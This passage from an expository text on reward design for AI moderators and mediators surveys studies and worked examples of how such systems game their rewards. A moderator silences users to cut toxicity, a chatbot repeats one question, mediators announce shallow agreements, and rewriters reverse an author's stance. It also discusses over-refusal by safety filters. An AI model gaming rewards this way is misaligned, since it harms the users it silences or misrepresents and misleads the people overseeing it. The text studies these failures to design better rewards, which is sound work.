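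Penalizing rises in toxicity as well as rewarding falls removes the extra reward for the quarrel. It now gets −0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0, the same as the calm thread. Without discounting, the rewards always add up to the first score minus the last, whatever happened in between. But the moderator can still get more reward by silencing people than by calming them. If a thread starts at 0.8, persuading people to calm down to 0.2 gets a reward of 0.6, while muting everyone gets 0.8 if the code scores an empty thread as 0.

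There is a way of rewarding change that provably leaves the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell set it out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), and it goes by the name of potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state of the conversation a number Φ, its potential, which says how promising that state is. At each step the moderator receives its ordinary reward plus

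F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the old state and s′ the new one. In the return, step t counts with weight γᵗ, so the first part of each bonus cancels the second part of the next:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

as long as the potential is 0 once the conversation has ended. The moderator has no control over the state in which it found the conversation. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the policy that was best before the bonus is still best.

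This applies to a suppressive policy too. If the potential in the ten-person forum is minus the toxicity of one round, it starts at −2.2. Without discounting, shaping then raises every total under the plain toxicity penalty by 2.2, to −19.8 for doing nothing, −18.4 for warning, −5.8 for banning the two rude users and 2.2 for muting everyone. Muting everyone still scores highest, by the same margin. Shaping can help a moderator learn sooner what its reward favors, but it can't correct a reward that favors the wrong policy.

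Potential-based shaping is most useful when the reward is sound but arrives late. Suppose the moderator gets a reward of 1 for a good ending, and the potential is a model's estimate of the chance of one. If a question raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6, the moderator gets about 0.2 immediately instead of waiting for days. If it finds wording that wrongly raises the estimate to 0.9, it gets 0.5 at first but loses it by the end of the thread, so only the real ending affects how much it gains overall. This makes a doubtful prediction much safer as a potential than as the reward itself. However, the conversation still has to run to its end, with real or simulated people, which is what Hong and colleagues wanted to avoid. The proof also concerns only the best possible policy, so a poor potential can still waste a lot of training time.

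### Rewarding a good habit

Designers who can't wait for an outcome sometimes reward a habit that tends to accompany good outcomes. One such habit is asking questions, which can show people that somebody is listening. Saleh and colleagues rewarded a chatbot whenever its reply contained both a question word and a question mark. They trained it by having it talk to a fixed copy of itself, for three turns each, because longer exchanges tended to drift off topic.

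The version trained only on word choices quickly learned to repeat a single question. It scored higher on the question reward than the version with two levels. Paid crowd workers then talked to ten bots, one for each combination of five rewards and two training methods, and rated them on quality, fluency, diversity and how well the replies fitted what the person had said. The repetitive bot came last, with a total of 9.80 out of 28. The two-level bot with the same reward came first, with 14.14. So the training method can determine whether a bot exploits a reward that is trivial to exploit.

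People could stop chatting with a bot after three turns, and Saleh and colleagues treated longer chats as a sign of engagement. Yet the worst-rated of the ten bots had the longest chats, with an average length of 12.98, compared with 11.68 for the best-rated bot. Perhaps people felt they ought to answer its question, or wanted to see whether it would ask a different one. The number of messages after a moderator speaks is just as ambiguous. Ben and Ana might write more because the moderator helped them, or because it keeps asking Ben how that makes him feel.

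The researchers combined five rewards, covering positive sentiment, questions, repetition, similarity to the other speaker's words, and toxicity, so that exploiting one would lower the bot's score on another. With word-level training, this still produced slightly lower ratings than the original chatbot, 13.84 against 14.27. The two-level version reached 14.49. Saleh and colleagues thought toxicity was harder to exploit than questions. That may be true of a chatbot that has to answer every message, but a moderator can exploit it by removing the person it is talking to.

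### Quick interventions and useful ones

Rewarding a moderator for speaking promptly when a discussion goes wrong is also a mistake, even though promptness is a good habit. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as mediators in simulated disputes, based on real conflicts over matters such as hospital closures. Before each party's turn, the mediator decided whether to speak. The benchmark doesn't train the mediators, but a designer might be tempted to use measures like these as a reward.

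Another model scores how far the parties agree after each turn, from 0 to 1. Timeliness measures how soon the mediator speaks after agreement falls by at least 0.1. An immediate response scores 100, and saying nothing for ten turns scores 0. Consensus gain compares the final level of agreement with that in a matched run without a mediator:

gain = 100 × (S_with − S_without) / (1 − S_without)

If the parties would have reached 0.5 alone and reach 0.65 with help, the mediator has closed 30% of the remaining gap.

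| Mediator | Turns on which it spoke | Timeliness | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% | 79.9 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 80.9 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8% | 76.4 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16.4% | 79.0 | 21.0 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 20.4 |
| Solar Pro 3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 15.7 |

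The two mediators that spoke most had the best timeliness and the lowest consensus gain. The formula doesn't penalize speaking, so a mediator that spoke on every turn would score a perfect 100. One that spoke at random on 32% of turns would score about 79, assuming it could respond on the same turn as the drop. Solar Pro 3's 84.6 is therefore only slightly better than chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 spoke half as often. Speaking at random at that rate would score about 57, so its 75.8 reflects much better timing.

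Speaking less isn't enough, though. Nemotron spoke the least of the mediators and ranked near the bottom. DeepSeek and Gemma spoke equally often, and Gemma reacted slightly faster, but DeepSeek's consensus gain was 50% larger than Gemma's. Much of that difference must come from what they said.

*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, went further in penalizing silence. It counts the response time as infinite if the mediator never speaks after a drop in agreement, even if the parties resolve the problem themselves. It measures an intervention's effect by comparing the trend in agreement over the five turns before it and the five turns after. Used as a reward, this comparison would have the same fault as rewarding falls in toxicity. Arguments often cool down after their worst moment anyway, so a mediator could wait for that moment, say anything, and be rewarded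 for the recovery.

Consensus gain avoids this because the matched run would contain the recovery too. It also gives no automatic credit for driving people away, because if a party walks out, the simulation ends in an impasse with whatever agreement the parties had reached by then. But a mediator could raise agreement without giving both parties a fair hearing, by pressuring whichever one gives in more easily. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out satisfaction, fairness and trust.

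### Asking a language model how it went

*ProMediConv* used a judgment of the outcome as a training reward. Its strategy planner first learned from legal mediation cases reconstructed from published casebooks, then practised in 1,000 simulated disputes. After each of the mediator's turns, the system asked a language model several times to choose one of four verdicts on the dispute, ranging from worse to resolved. It converted the answers to numbers and used their average as the reward. The training method was REINFORCE, which raises the probability of each chosen strategy in proportion to the return that followed it.

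The share of disputes resolved rose from 77% before this practice to 91% after it, and the average dispute took about one turn less. However, the model that supplied the reward also judged whether a dispute was resolved. A separate measure tracks how far each party moves, on average, through four stages from denying all responsibility to accepting a settlement. It barely changed, from 0.97 stages to 0.99. A smaller gain on this measure is unsurprising, because the reward contained no direct information about the parties' stages. Still, nearly all the measured improvement was in the judgments of the same model whose rewards were used to train the planner.

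The paper describes a failure it calls "Short-cut Resolution", in which a mediator reaches a superficial agreement without dealing with everyone's claims. In one simulated case, Mr Li's cat has bitten Mrs Qiu. ChatGPT, following a prompt, announced an agreement after 12 turns, although Mr Li had accepted only partial responsibility and Mrs Qiu still wanted her costs covered fairly. The trained mediator took 14 turns, and both parties explicitly accepted the terms. Both outcomes earned the full reward of 1, so the reward wouldn't have discouraged the shortcut. The case isn't evidence that training causes such shortcuts, because the mediator that took this one was only prompted.

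The reward for each of the four answers also matters. If "improved" earned, say, 0.5 on every turn, a mediator could get 5 points from ten turns of slow progress and only 1 from settling the dispute at once. Basing each turn's reward on the change in the judged state, with a penalty when it gets worse, would remove that incentive to prolong the dispute.

### When to stay quiet

The planner in *ProMediConv* never learns when to stay silent, because another model decides whose turn it is. A forum moderator constantly has to decide whether to speak, and in most threads the right choice is to say nothing.

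It makes more sense to reward an intervention for the difference it makes than to give the moderator a fixed bonus for silence. A large bonus produces a moderator that never speaks, and a small one may do nothing in threads where speaking earns a little every time. In a simulation, a developer can copy a thread at the moment of decision, let the moderator speak in one copy and stay silent in the other, and compare the endings over several runs. Silence then earns 0, and speaking earns the improvement minus a penalty for interrupting people. With a penalty of 0.05, a question that raises the chance of a good ending from 0.40 to 0.60 earns 0.15. One that raises it from 0.60 to 0.63 earns -0.02, so the moderator does better to stay silent.

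The penalty for intervening can be small and constant, but the benefit depends on timing. In the disputes that Yun and colleagues simulated, interventions worked best early on when the parties were stubborn or quick to anger. With three parties or a long history, they worked better later, when a summary could help. A rule such as "speak at most once in ten messages" would not account for these differences in timing.

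The choice of training threads matters just as much. Yun and colleagues kept only disputes that had failed three times without a mediator, which is sensible for testing whether mediators can help. But a moderator trained only on such threads would rarely see people settle an argument themselves, and would learn that its own silence leads to failure. The training set also needs plenty of ordinary quarrels that end without intervention.

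Developers can't copy a thread on a live forum, but they can have the moderator stay silent in a random share of the cases where it would otherwise speak. Comparing those threads with the ones where it spoke shows whether its interventions help on average, though detecting a small effect takes hundreds of threads in each group. The experiment also leaves some people without help, so developers should exclude threats and other serious abuse from it.

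Even then, the comparison is useful only if a good ending is defined well. Suppose the moderator says nothing while Ben insults Ana, and after three messages she gives up and leaves. The thread then goes quiet. If a good ending means only low toxicity, the moderator gets the full reward for saying nothing.

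## Rewarding better tone instead of removal

If a designer wants Ana to stay and the conversation to become kinder, the reward has to depend on both. It should be high when a speaker stays, still makes her point, and drops the hostility. This is easiest to try in a tool that suggests rewordings, because the developer can compare each rewrite with the original.

### Paying for tone and meaning together

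Suppose Ana doesn't leave the thread and instead drafts an angry reply to Ben: "My mother can't climb the tram steps, you smug idiot. Put the parking back." The tool scores each possible version on two scales from 0 to 1. Appropriateness, A, measures how acceptable the wording is in a debate, and content preservation, P, measures how much of the original meaning survives. The reward is a weighted sum,

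r = wA + (1 − w)P,

where w is the weight on appropriateness. The table gives invented scores for three versions and the reward each earns under two weightings.

| Version | A | P | Reward at w = 0.5 | Reward at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| "Everyone's needs deserve respect." | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| "My mother can't climb the tram steps. Please put the parking back." | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

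With equal weights, the civil version that keeps Ana's point scores highest by a wide margin. At w = 0.9, the platitude scores highest, although it omits her mother and the parking. If the classifier rates an empty text as perfectly appropriate, deleting the comment would score 0.90 at that weight and also beat the civil version, so this reward can teach suppression too.

Any weight between 0.2 and about 0.86 favors the civil version, but the range is this wide only if P measures meaning well. Automatic measures can give low scores to good rewordings that share few words with the original. If P were only 0.4 for the civil version and 0.25 for the platitude, the civil version would win only for weights between about 0.43 and 0.6. The tool would leave the insult in at lower weights and replace the comment with the platitude at higher ones.

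Multiplying the two scores is less fragile than adding them, because a perfect score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. With the scores in the table, the unchanged comment earns 0.10, the platitude 0.20, the civil version 0.72 and deletion nothing. With the lower similarity scores, the civil version still earns more, 0.36 against 0.25.

### What a trained rewriter did to people's arguments

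Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues tested the weighted sum in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*. They prompted Alpaca, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, to make arguments more appropriate with minimal changes. They then trained it with PPO on 35,537 online arguments that a classifier had labeled inappropriate.

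A came from the same kind of classifier. An earlier project had trained it on 2,191 arguments, each labeled by three annotators. The classifier covers more than rudeness, since the project's list of 14 flaws includes toxic emotions and missing intelligibility. For P, the team used BERTScore, which matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account.

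They trained four rewriters, with weights of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. The paper's equation applies the weight to similarity, but these values make sense only as weights on appropriateness. A KL penalty was meant to keep the rewriters close to the original model, but its β was only about 0.0019. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward gain of 0.01 would multiply a rewrite's probability by about 218.

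Five freelancers also rewrote the 225 test arguments, for comparison. Fifteen other people then rated the rewrites from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, which gave each method an average rank from 1 (best) to 6.

| Rewriter | Classifier finds it appropriate | BERTScore | Human rating: appropriate | Human rating: meaning kept | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 62% | 0.62 | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
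| w = 0.4 | 37% | 0.81 | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| w = 0.5 | 83% | 0.47 | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| w = 0.6 | 93% | 0.36 | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| w = 1 | 96% | 0.25 | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Human writers | 77% | 0.39 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 took the rewriter from barely editing to losing much of the content. This would be consistent with a similarity measure that undervalues good rewordings. The human rewrites support this explanation, because they had a lower BERTScore than the equal-we
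ight rewriter's output even though raters thought they kept slightly more of the meaning.

Equal weighting raised the share of rewrites that the classifier scored as appropriate from 62% to 83%. But on average, human raters gave the trained model slightly lower marks for appropriateness than the untrained one, and much lower marks for keeping the meaning. In the pairwise comparisons, the trained model did only a little better than the untrained one.

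The raters' favorite was the rewriter that ignored meaning, which came first for 45% of the arguments, compared with 20% for the human versions. This is partly because they were asked about overall quality and appropriateness. Agreement among the raters was also modest. And they hadn't written the arguments themselves; Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that an author might judge the same rewrite differently. A developer who trained a reward on these preferences would teach the tool that it can lose a writer's point as long as readers like the result.

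The paper's examples show how much of a comment's meaning can be lost in rewriting. One commenter complained that "some dumb Texan" had invaded a country and got away with it, and wanted him and Tony Blair tried for war crimes and executed or imprisoned. The rewriter with w = 0.4 corrected a typo and changed nothing else. The one with equal weights wrote about international reactions to the German invasion of Poland and dropped the demand for a trial. The version trained only on appropriateness implied that British leaders had already faced justice.

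In another example, the author opposed abortion, but the rewriter with w = 0.6 had him conclude that every woman has the right to make the decision for herself. If a platform posted that under his name, he would be publicly arguing for the other side.

Raters reported that such reversals were rare, and more of a problem in short arguments. Sometimes the change was as small as turning "not" into "is". A similarity score may barely drop when this happens, because nearly all the words still match, as they do in "Put the parking back" and "Don't put the parking back". A check on meaning should therefore test the author's stance separately, for instance by asking another model whether somebody who agreed with the first version would also agree with the second.

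### Newer rewriters

Researchers have since moved from PPO to GRPO. *Text Detoxification* (2025) uses GRPO to train a rewriter on toxic texts without human labels, which are expensive and distressing to produce. Its reward combines semantic similarity with a score for how well the rewrite removes toxicity. The stated aim is to keep the original stance and intent, but similarity measures both imperfectly, so the reward may have the same weakness as BERTScore.

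*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the work by Ziegenbein and colleagues and uses their four PPO rewriters as baselines. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a reward for the appropriateness of the whole argument and three classifiers that evaluate individual edits on criteria including similarity and fluency. They also trained versions without one or more of these classifiers to see what each contributes.

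Scoring each edit separately could help with credit assignment. If a rewrite removes "you smug idiot" but also deletes the tram steps, a single score for the whole text rewards or penalizes both changes together. With separate scores, training can encourage removing the insult and discourage deleting the steps.

### Rewarding advice for the improvement it brings

Unlike a rewriter, which produces the new text itself, a moderator often has to advise someone else and hope they follow the advice. Research on chatbot safety offers a close parallel. Developers often add a filter that replaces any chatbot answer it classifies as unsafe with a refusal. The filter catches dangerous answers but also blocks harmless ones, such as a reply to "How can I steal someone's heart?"

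*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the filter with a model that gives feedback. One model drafts an answer, and the feedback agent labels it as unsafe, needlessly refusing or fine. If the draft has a problem, the feedback agent explains what to change and the first model revises the answer. Both models start as copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and are trained together with reinforcement learning.

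A language model acting as a judge gives each answer a score of 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's improvement score is then

D = score after the advice − score before it.

If the first draft refuses to discuss stealing hearts and the revised answer offers romantic advice, D is 1. If the revised answer is still a refusal, D is 0. If advice turns a helpful answer into a refusal, D is −1. So the agent gains nothing by getting harmless answers blocked. The full reward is

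R = αDL + λL + γF,

where L is 1 if the agent's labels match the judge's, F is 1 if its output has the required format, and α, λ and γ are weights. Multiplying D by L means that the agent earns credit for an improvement only if it diagnosed the draft correctly. Without this condition, its labels became less accurate during training.

However, multiplying by L also removes the penalty for spoiling a good answer. The agent gives advice only when it labels a draft as faulty, so if it spoils a good answer, its label must have been wrong and L is 0. In the first stage of training, the agent still loses the separate reward for correct labels. In the second stage, λ is 0, so spoiling a good answer earns the same reward as staying silent.

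The table gives average rates for three sets of prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and two sets of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Model trained without an adviser | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same model with a filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Adviser without training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
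| Model and adviser trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter reduced unsafe answers both times but increased refusals. Training the model and adviser together achieved the lowest rates of each. Training also reduced the share of ordinary requests on which the adviser gave advice from 42.6% to 6.7%.

To test the improvement score, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the score of the revised answer. Unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 8.4%, while needless refusals fell from 7.6% to 6.7%. So rewarding improvement mainly made the answers safer.

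They also tried giving the original model a correct but generic message, such as an instruction to avoid unsafe content. The rate of needless refusals was still 16.6%, perhaps because a generic message gives the model no reason to stop treating a particular question as dangerous. People whose messages are labeled "toxic" may also need a reason to change their minds.

A designer can apply the same idea to a forum by scoring a comment 1 if it is civil and still makes its author's point, and 0 otherwise. A suggestion that turns Ana's draft into the civil version earns 1. One that leads her to post the platitude earns 0, because her draft and the platitude both score 0. Advice that makes a civil comment meaningless earns −1, if the designer keeps that penalty. A forum moderator needs this penalty more than a chatbot's adviser does, because people resent being corrected for no reason.

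However, unlike a person, the model that received the advice in this experiment had no opinion to defend, and training improved its use of the advice. Ana can't be retrained that way, and she can ignore the moderator, argue with it, or leave and tell her friends about it. The adviser also sometimes wrote the ideal answer for the other model to follow. If a moderator did that for Ana, her improved score might show only that she had posted the moderator's words.

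### Whether people respond

Counterspeech researchers have used old threads to predict people's reactions, but few have tested whether advice changes people's behavior. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues tested this on Reddit. They contacted moderators of 58 communities, and seven communities agreed to take part, including large ones about cute animals and technology, and two about India.

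The researchers invited people after a moderator or an automated tool removed one of their comments, if Perspective also gave the comment a high toxicity score. The threshold was 0.7 for comments removed by people and 0.85 for those removed automatically. Some comments that met both conditions were still doubtful cases. A random sample of ten included one that scored 0.91: "I taught mine 'fuck off' and they do, indeed, fuck off."

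The researchers contacted 7,393 people, of whom 893 agreed to take part without pay. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of the chatbots or to a control group with no chat. The experiment ran in two waves from August 2023 to April 2024.

| Wave | Condition | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No chat | 91 |
| 1 | General discussion of the removed comment | 106 |
| 1 | Stories about the harm of toxic comments | 98 |
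| 1 | Appeals to the community's norms and rules | 101 |
| 2 | No chat | 249 |
| 2 | Question about what makes conversations productive | 135 |
| 2 | Question about behavior they weren't proud of | 113 |

In the first wave, the bot began by quoting the removed comment and asking why the person had written it. Many people became defensive or found the bot condescending. For the second wave, the team made the bot more casual and had it ask about online behavior in general. The share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which people reflected on their behavior rose from 12% to 34%. Some people apologized, asked for advice or promised to do better.

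Their behavior over the next month showed no measurable improvement. Compared with the control group, average toxicity fell by 0.09 standard deviations in the first wave (95% confidence interval −0.32 to 0.15) and rose by 0.05 in the second (−0.13 to 0.22). A large improvement looks unlikely, especially from the second wave's bots, but a small one is possible.

The share of people who had another comment removed, roughly 60 to 70%, also barely changed. The chats had no clear effect on how much people posted, in the community or on Reddit as a whole. So the bots don't seem to have silenced people or improved their tone.

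If a designer had rewarded the chatbots for producing reflective conversations, the second wave's bots would have received much higher rewards than the first wave's, even though there was no detectable difference in later toxicity. Whether an individual had a reflective or hostile conversation also didn't predict a change in their behavior.

Foote and colleagues suggest that people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or sincerely meant to change and failed. They also suggest that those who responded well may have seldom posted abuse to begin with, leaving little room for improvement. People with a more toxic record were more likely to have hostile conversations, which fits this last explanation.

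The experiment tested one short conversation, usually about three messages from each side. The bots used GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4, without further training. Current models might be more persuasive, and repeated conversations might have more effect. But a model that changes minds in paid laboratory studies may not change the habits of people who never asked for its help.

The bots in the role-playing study by Cho and colleagues (2023) were also better at giving feedback than at improving users' behavior. The best of them used Socratic questions, which ask people to examine their own beliefs. Other people who read the transcripts rated all the GPT-4 bots significantly less effective at making users respectful and cooperative than the participants had.

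This disagreement matters for anyone who wants to use such ratings as a reward. An observer can't tell everything the user felt from a transcript, and the user may overstate how much they have changed. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer the survey. Its answers correlated at only 0.37 with the participants' own ratings of respect, and it rated the weakest bots too highly. The number of words people wrote was an even poorer guide, with a correlation of 0.09. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would still have only the transcript to judge from.

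Helping people while they write may work better than talking to them after a removal. Cho and colleagues describe an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023) that used language models to suggest replies to people discussing politics with each other. *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* claims in its subtitle that such interventions "can improve online political conversations at scale". Foote and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Twitter by Katsaros and colleagues. According to its title, intervening while people composed tweets reduced offensive content.

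Both approaches reach people before they have posted, when taking advice hurts their pride less, and both leave the final wording to the author. But people who have agreed to discuss politics with a partner are easier to help than people who have just had a comment removed, so Argyle and colleagues' result can't make up for the lack of effect on Reddit. If the goal is a lasting change in tone, we would need evidence both that people accept a rewriting tool's suggestions and that they write more civilly without them.

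### Keeping people's own voices

A tool that rewrites people's messages can change more than their tone. Ziegenbein and colleagues consider it ethically doubtful to alter a text without its author's agreement, and they don't recommend their system for real platforms yet. The simplest safeguard is to offer rewrites as suggestions that the author can accept, edit or ignore. *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) presents a design along these lines that shows the original and the rewrite side by side, scores their similarity and ranks several candidate rewrites. A separate classifier detects whether a message needs a rewrite.

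Rewarding the tool only for suggestions that the message's author accepts can also improve the design. Suppose a complete rewrite would improve Ana's message by 0.4, but she would accept it only one time in five. Its expected reward is 0.08. Deleting "you smug idiot" would improve the message by 0.3, and if she would accept that three times in five, its expected reward is 0.18. The tool would learn to suggest the smaller change.

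But people may accept a rewrite without agreeing with it. If Ana has to click through three warnings to post her original words, she may accept the rewrite because she is tired of clicking. She may also abandon the message, which would look like a success if the forum measures only the number of rude posts. The designer therefore has to record abandoned drafts separately and shouldn't make the original harder to post unless it breaks the platform's rules.

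Even optional suggestions can push everybody toward one style. A participant in *Taming Toxic Talk* accused the bot of enforcing "namby-pamby speech patterns". The complaint has some basis, because the rewriter trained only on appropriateness kept almost none of the author's wording. It scored 0.05 on a scale where 1 means that a rewrite keeps the original wording. The human writers also changed a lot, scoring 0.18.

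The classifier's definition of appropriateness contributes to this. Its training data is in English and reflects a Western view of good debate, and the classifier treats unclear writing as a flaw. Language models are also biased toward standard English, and together these biases could lead a tool to "correct" a speaker of African American English who had insulted nobody. If she sees such suggestions every time she posts, the message is that her ordinary way of speaking is a problem.

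One remedy is to stop rewarding improvements once a message is acceptable. If the designer caps A at 0.8 in Ana's example, the platitude gets no extra reward for being perfectly inoffensive. Even at w = 0.9, it earns 0.74 and the civil version earns 0.80. The tool also gets no reward for polishing a message that already scores above the cap. The cap only works if the classifier treats dialects fairly, because the tool would still be rewarded for rewriting a message wrongly scored at 0.5.

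Polite hostility is harder to deal with. Suppose somebody writes that Ana's family are vermin who should get out of town. A rewriter could change this to "I respectfully suggest that families like yours would be happier elsewhere." The tone is better and the meaning is intact, so the weighted sum gives it a high reward. A stricter meaning check would not help, because the rewrite preserves the hostile meaning. The rewrite may do more damage than the original, because it is more likely to get past the platform's filters and to sound reasonable to other readers.

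Ziegenbein and colleagues suggest that removing a sentence may be better when it contains only an irrelevant insult, and they warn that people could use a rewriter to find wording that a platform's classifier will accept. A tool should therefore check what a message says about its target before offering to improve the wording. If the point is that Ana's family should leave town, preserving it shouldn't earn a reward, and the moderator has to choose another response.

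## Protecting participation: several goals, limits and proportionate action

Rewording can't make every message harmless. When it fails, the moderator has to choose between leaving a harmful message up and silencing somebody. Its choice depends on how the designer has combined harm and participation. In the ten-person forum, let harm be the sum of the toxicity scores in a round, and let participation be the number of messages.

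### Weighted sums, targets and limits

A weighted sum rewards participation and subtracts harm multiplied by a fixed weight. A target sets desired values for participation and harm and penalizes the moderator for missing either one. A constraint limits harm, and the moderator keeps participation as high as it can within that limit.

The table applies all three to the forum. The weight on harm is 2, the target and the limit for harm are both 2.1, and the target for messages is 10. The loss in the fifth column is the sum of the squared relative misses, and it includes harm only when harm is above its target.

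| Action | Harm | Messages | Messages − 2 × harm (higher is better) | Loss from missed targets (lower is better) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.2 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.002 | No |
| Warn the two | 2.06 | 10 | 5.88 | 0 | Yes |
| Ban the two | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Mute everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The weighted sum favors the ban, but the targets and the constraint favor the warning because they give no credit for reducing harm below 2.1.

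The weighted sum is the per-message bonus in another form. With a weight of 2, each message contributes 1 − 2s, so silencing anybody who scores above 0.5 raises the total. It's also hard to predict what level of harm a given weight will produce. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, tested fixed weights on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 weights they tried came within a percentage point of that level. A method that adjusts the weight during training came that close with 15 of 20 settings, and its classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight, but each attempt requires a full training run.

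A weighted sum cannot select some compromises, whatever the weight. Suppose the moderator can mute the two rude users in every second round, and they come back slightly angrier, at 0.75. Harm then averages 1.55 and participation 9. This cooling-off beats the warning only if the weight is above 1.96, and it beats the ban only if the weight is below 1.33, so a weighted sum never selects it. However, it meets a harm limit of 1.6 and keeps more messages than the ban. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes this pull toward extreme solutions as a general fault of weighted sums. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found the same pull in reinforcement learning experiments, where 11 different weightings missed the compromises.

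Targets have a different weakness in that they barely penalize small losses of participation. The loss function squares each miss, so losing one message in ten adds a penalty of 0.01, losing two adds 0.04 and losing five adds 0.25. The first person silenced adds the smallest penalty, and on a platform of 10,000 equally active people, silencing a hundred adds only 0.0001. A designer who cares about each person's chance to speak is unlikely to choose a penalty that grows this way.

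A target can also penalize success. If the forum becomes pleasant enough to attract two more speakers, a two-sided target gives a penalty of 0.04, the same as for losing two. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes both two-sided targets and one-sided targets, which penalize misses in only one direction. A one-sided target is safer for participation. It is also safer for harm, because a moderator with a two-sided harm target would gain by letting in some abuse whenever the forum was unusually calm.

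### How training sets the price of harm

Let P be participation, H harm and d the limit. The problem is to maximize P subject to H ≤ d. Training usually replaces this with a sum,

P − λ(H − d),

in which λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, changes as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − d)).

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. While harm is above the limit, λ rises, which strengthens the policy's incentive to reduce harm. When harm is below the limit, λ falls, but the maximum keeps it from going below zero. At zero, only participation counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a learned price of violating the constraint.

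With d = 1, η = 0.5 and the original four actions, the forum starts with λ at 0 and the moderator doing nothing. Harm is 2.2, so λ rises to 0.6. At that value a warning is the best action, but it leaves harm at 2.06, so λ rises to 1.13 and then to 1.66. Now the ban is best. Harm drops to 0.8, below the limit, and λ starts to fall.

Under the plain toxicity penalty, the moderator would also remove the eight mild speakers. With a limit on harm, removing one of them loses a message and reduces the penalty by only 0.1λ, so removal would be worthwhile only if λ were above 10. Harm is already under the limit, so λ is falling and the moderator has no reason to remove them.

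The same isn't true of the two rude users. The multiplier λ stays near 1.59, the value at which warning and banning are about equally good. At that value, silencing anyone who scores above 1/1.59, or 0.63, raises the objective. The per-message bonus made warning and banning equal at the same threshold, so training sets the bonus that the designer would otherwise have had to guess.

The multiplier keeps rising and falling because neither action produces harm exactly at the limit. In the example, λ falls to 1.56 after the first ban, the warning becomes the best action again, harm rises, and λ jumps to 2.09. Over many updates, the moderator bans the two users about 84% of the time and warns them the rest of the time, which brings average harm to exactly 1. Whether the deployed moderator bans or warns them may then depend on when developers stopped training. A moderator that chose between the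 two actions at random could also meet the limit on average, but whether a rude user kept his account would depend on chance.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so the policy has time to adapt to each value. Another remedy damps the swings by also responding to the current size of the violation. Ramirez and colleagues tested damping on a small mathematical problem where every fixed weight leads to an extreme. Undamped updates don't converge on this problem, but damped updates found the right compromise at every limit the researchers tried.

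Developers can also add a multiplier to GRPO. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robots, compares each attempt with its group separately on reward and harm, then combines the two comparisons using the multiplier.

A chatbot that refuses every question is harmless but useless, like a forum where nobody can post. The clearest test on a language model comes from *Safe RLHF*, in which Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score how helpful an answer was and another to score how harmful it was. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot to be helpful while keeping average harm under a limit.

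For comparison, they tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. The lowest and highest weights sacrificed either safety or helpfulness for the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, did better, but GPT-4 still judged the results worse than the multiplier's. Over three rounds of training with the multiplier, harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.5%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. Each round added new training data, so these gains can't all be credited to the multiplier. But it was working as a limit should by the third round, when the chatbot was safe enough that training mostly held harm steady and improved helpfulness.

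Dai and colleagues also found that crowd workers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harm separately (69% and 67%) than when they gave one overall preference (62%). A forum could likewise ask its raters separately whether a message is abusive and whether it contributes something.

### How a limit can still exclude people

A constraint doesn't specify how the moderator should reach d. At d = 1, the moderator bans the two rude users because its warnings are too weak. At d = 0.5, it also has to remove three of the mild speakers, since each contributes 0.1. The moderator can meet any limit by muting everyone, and it may do so if the designer sets d too low.

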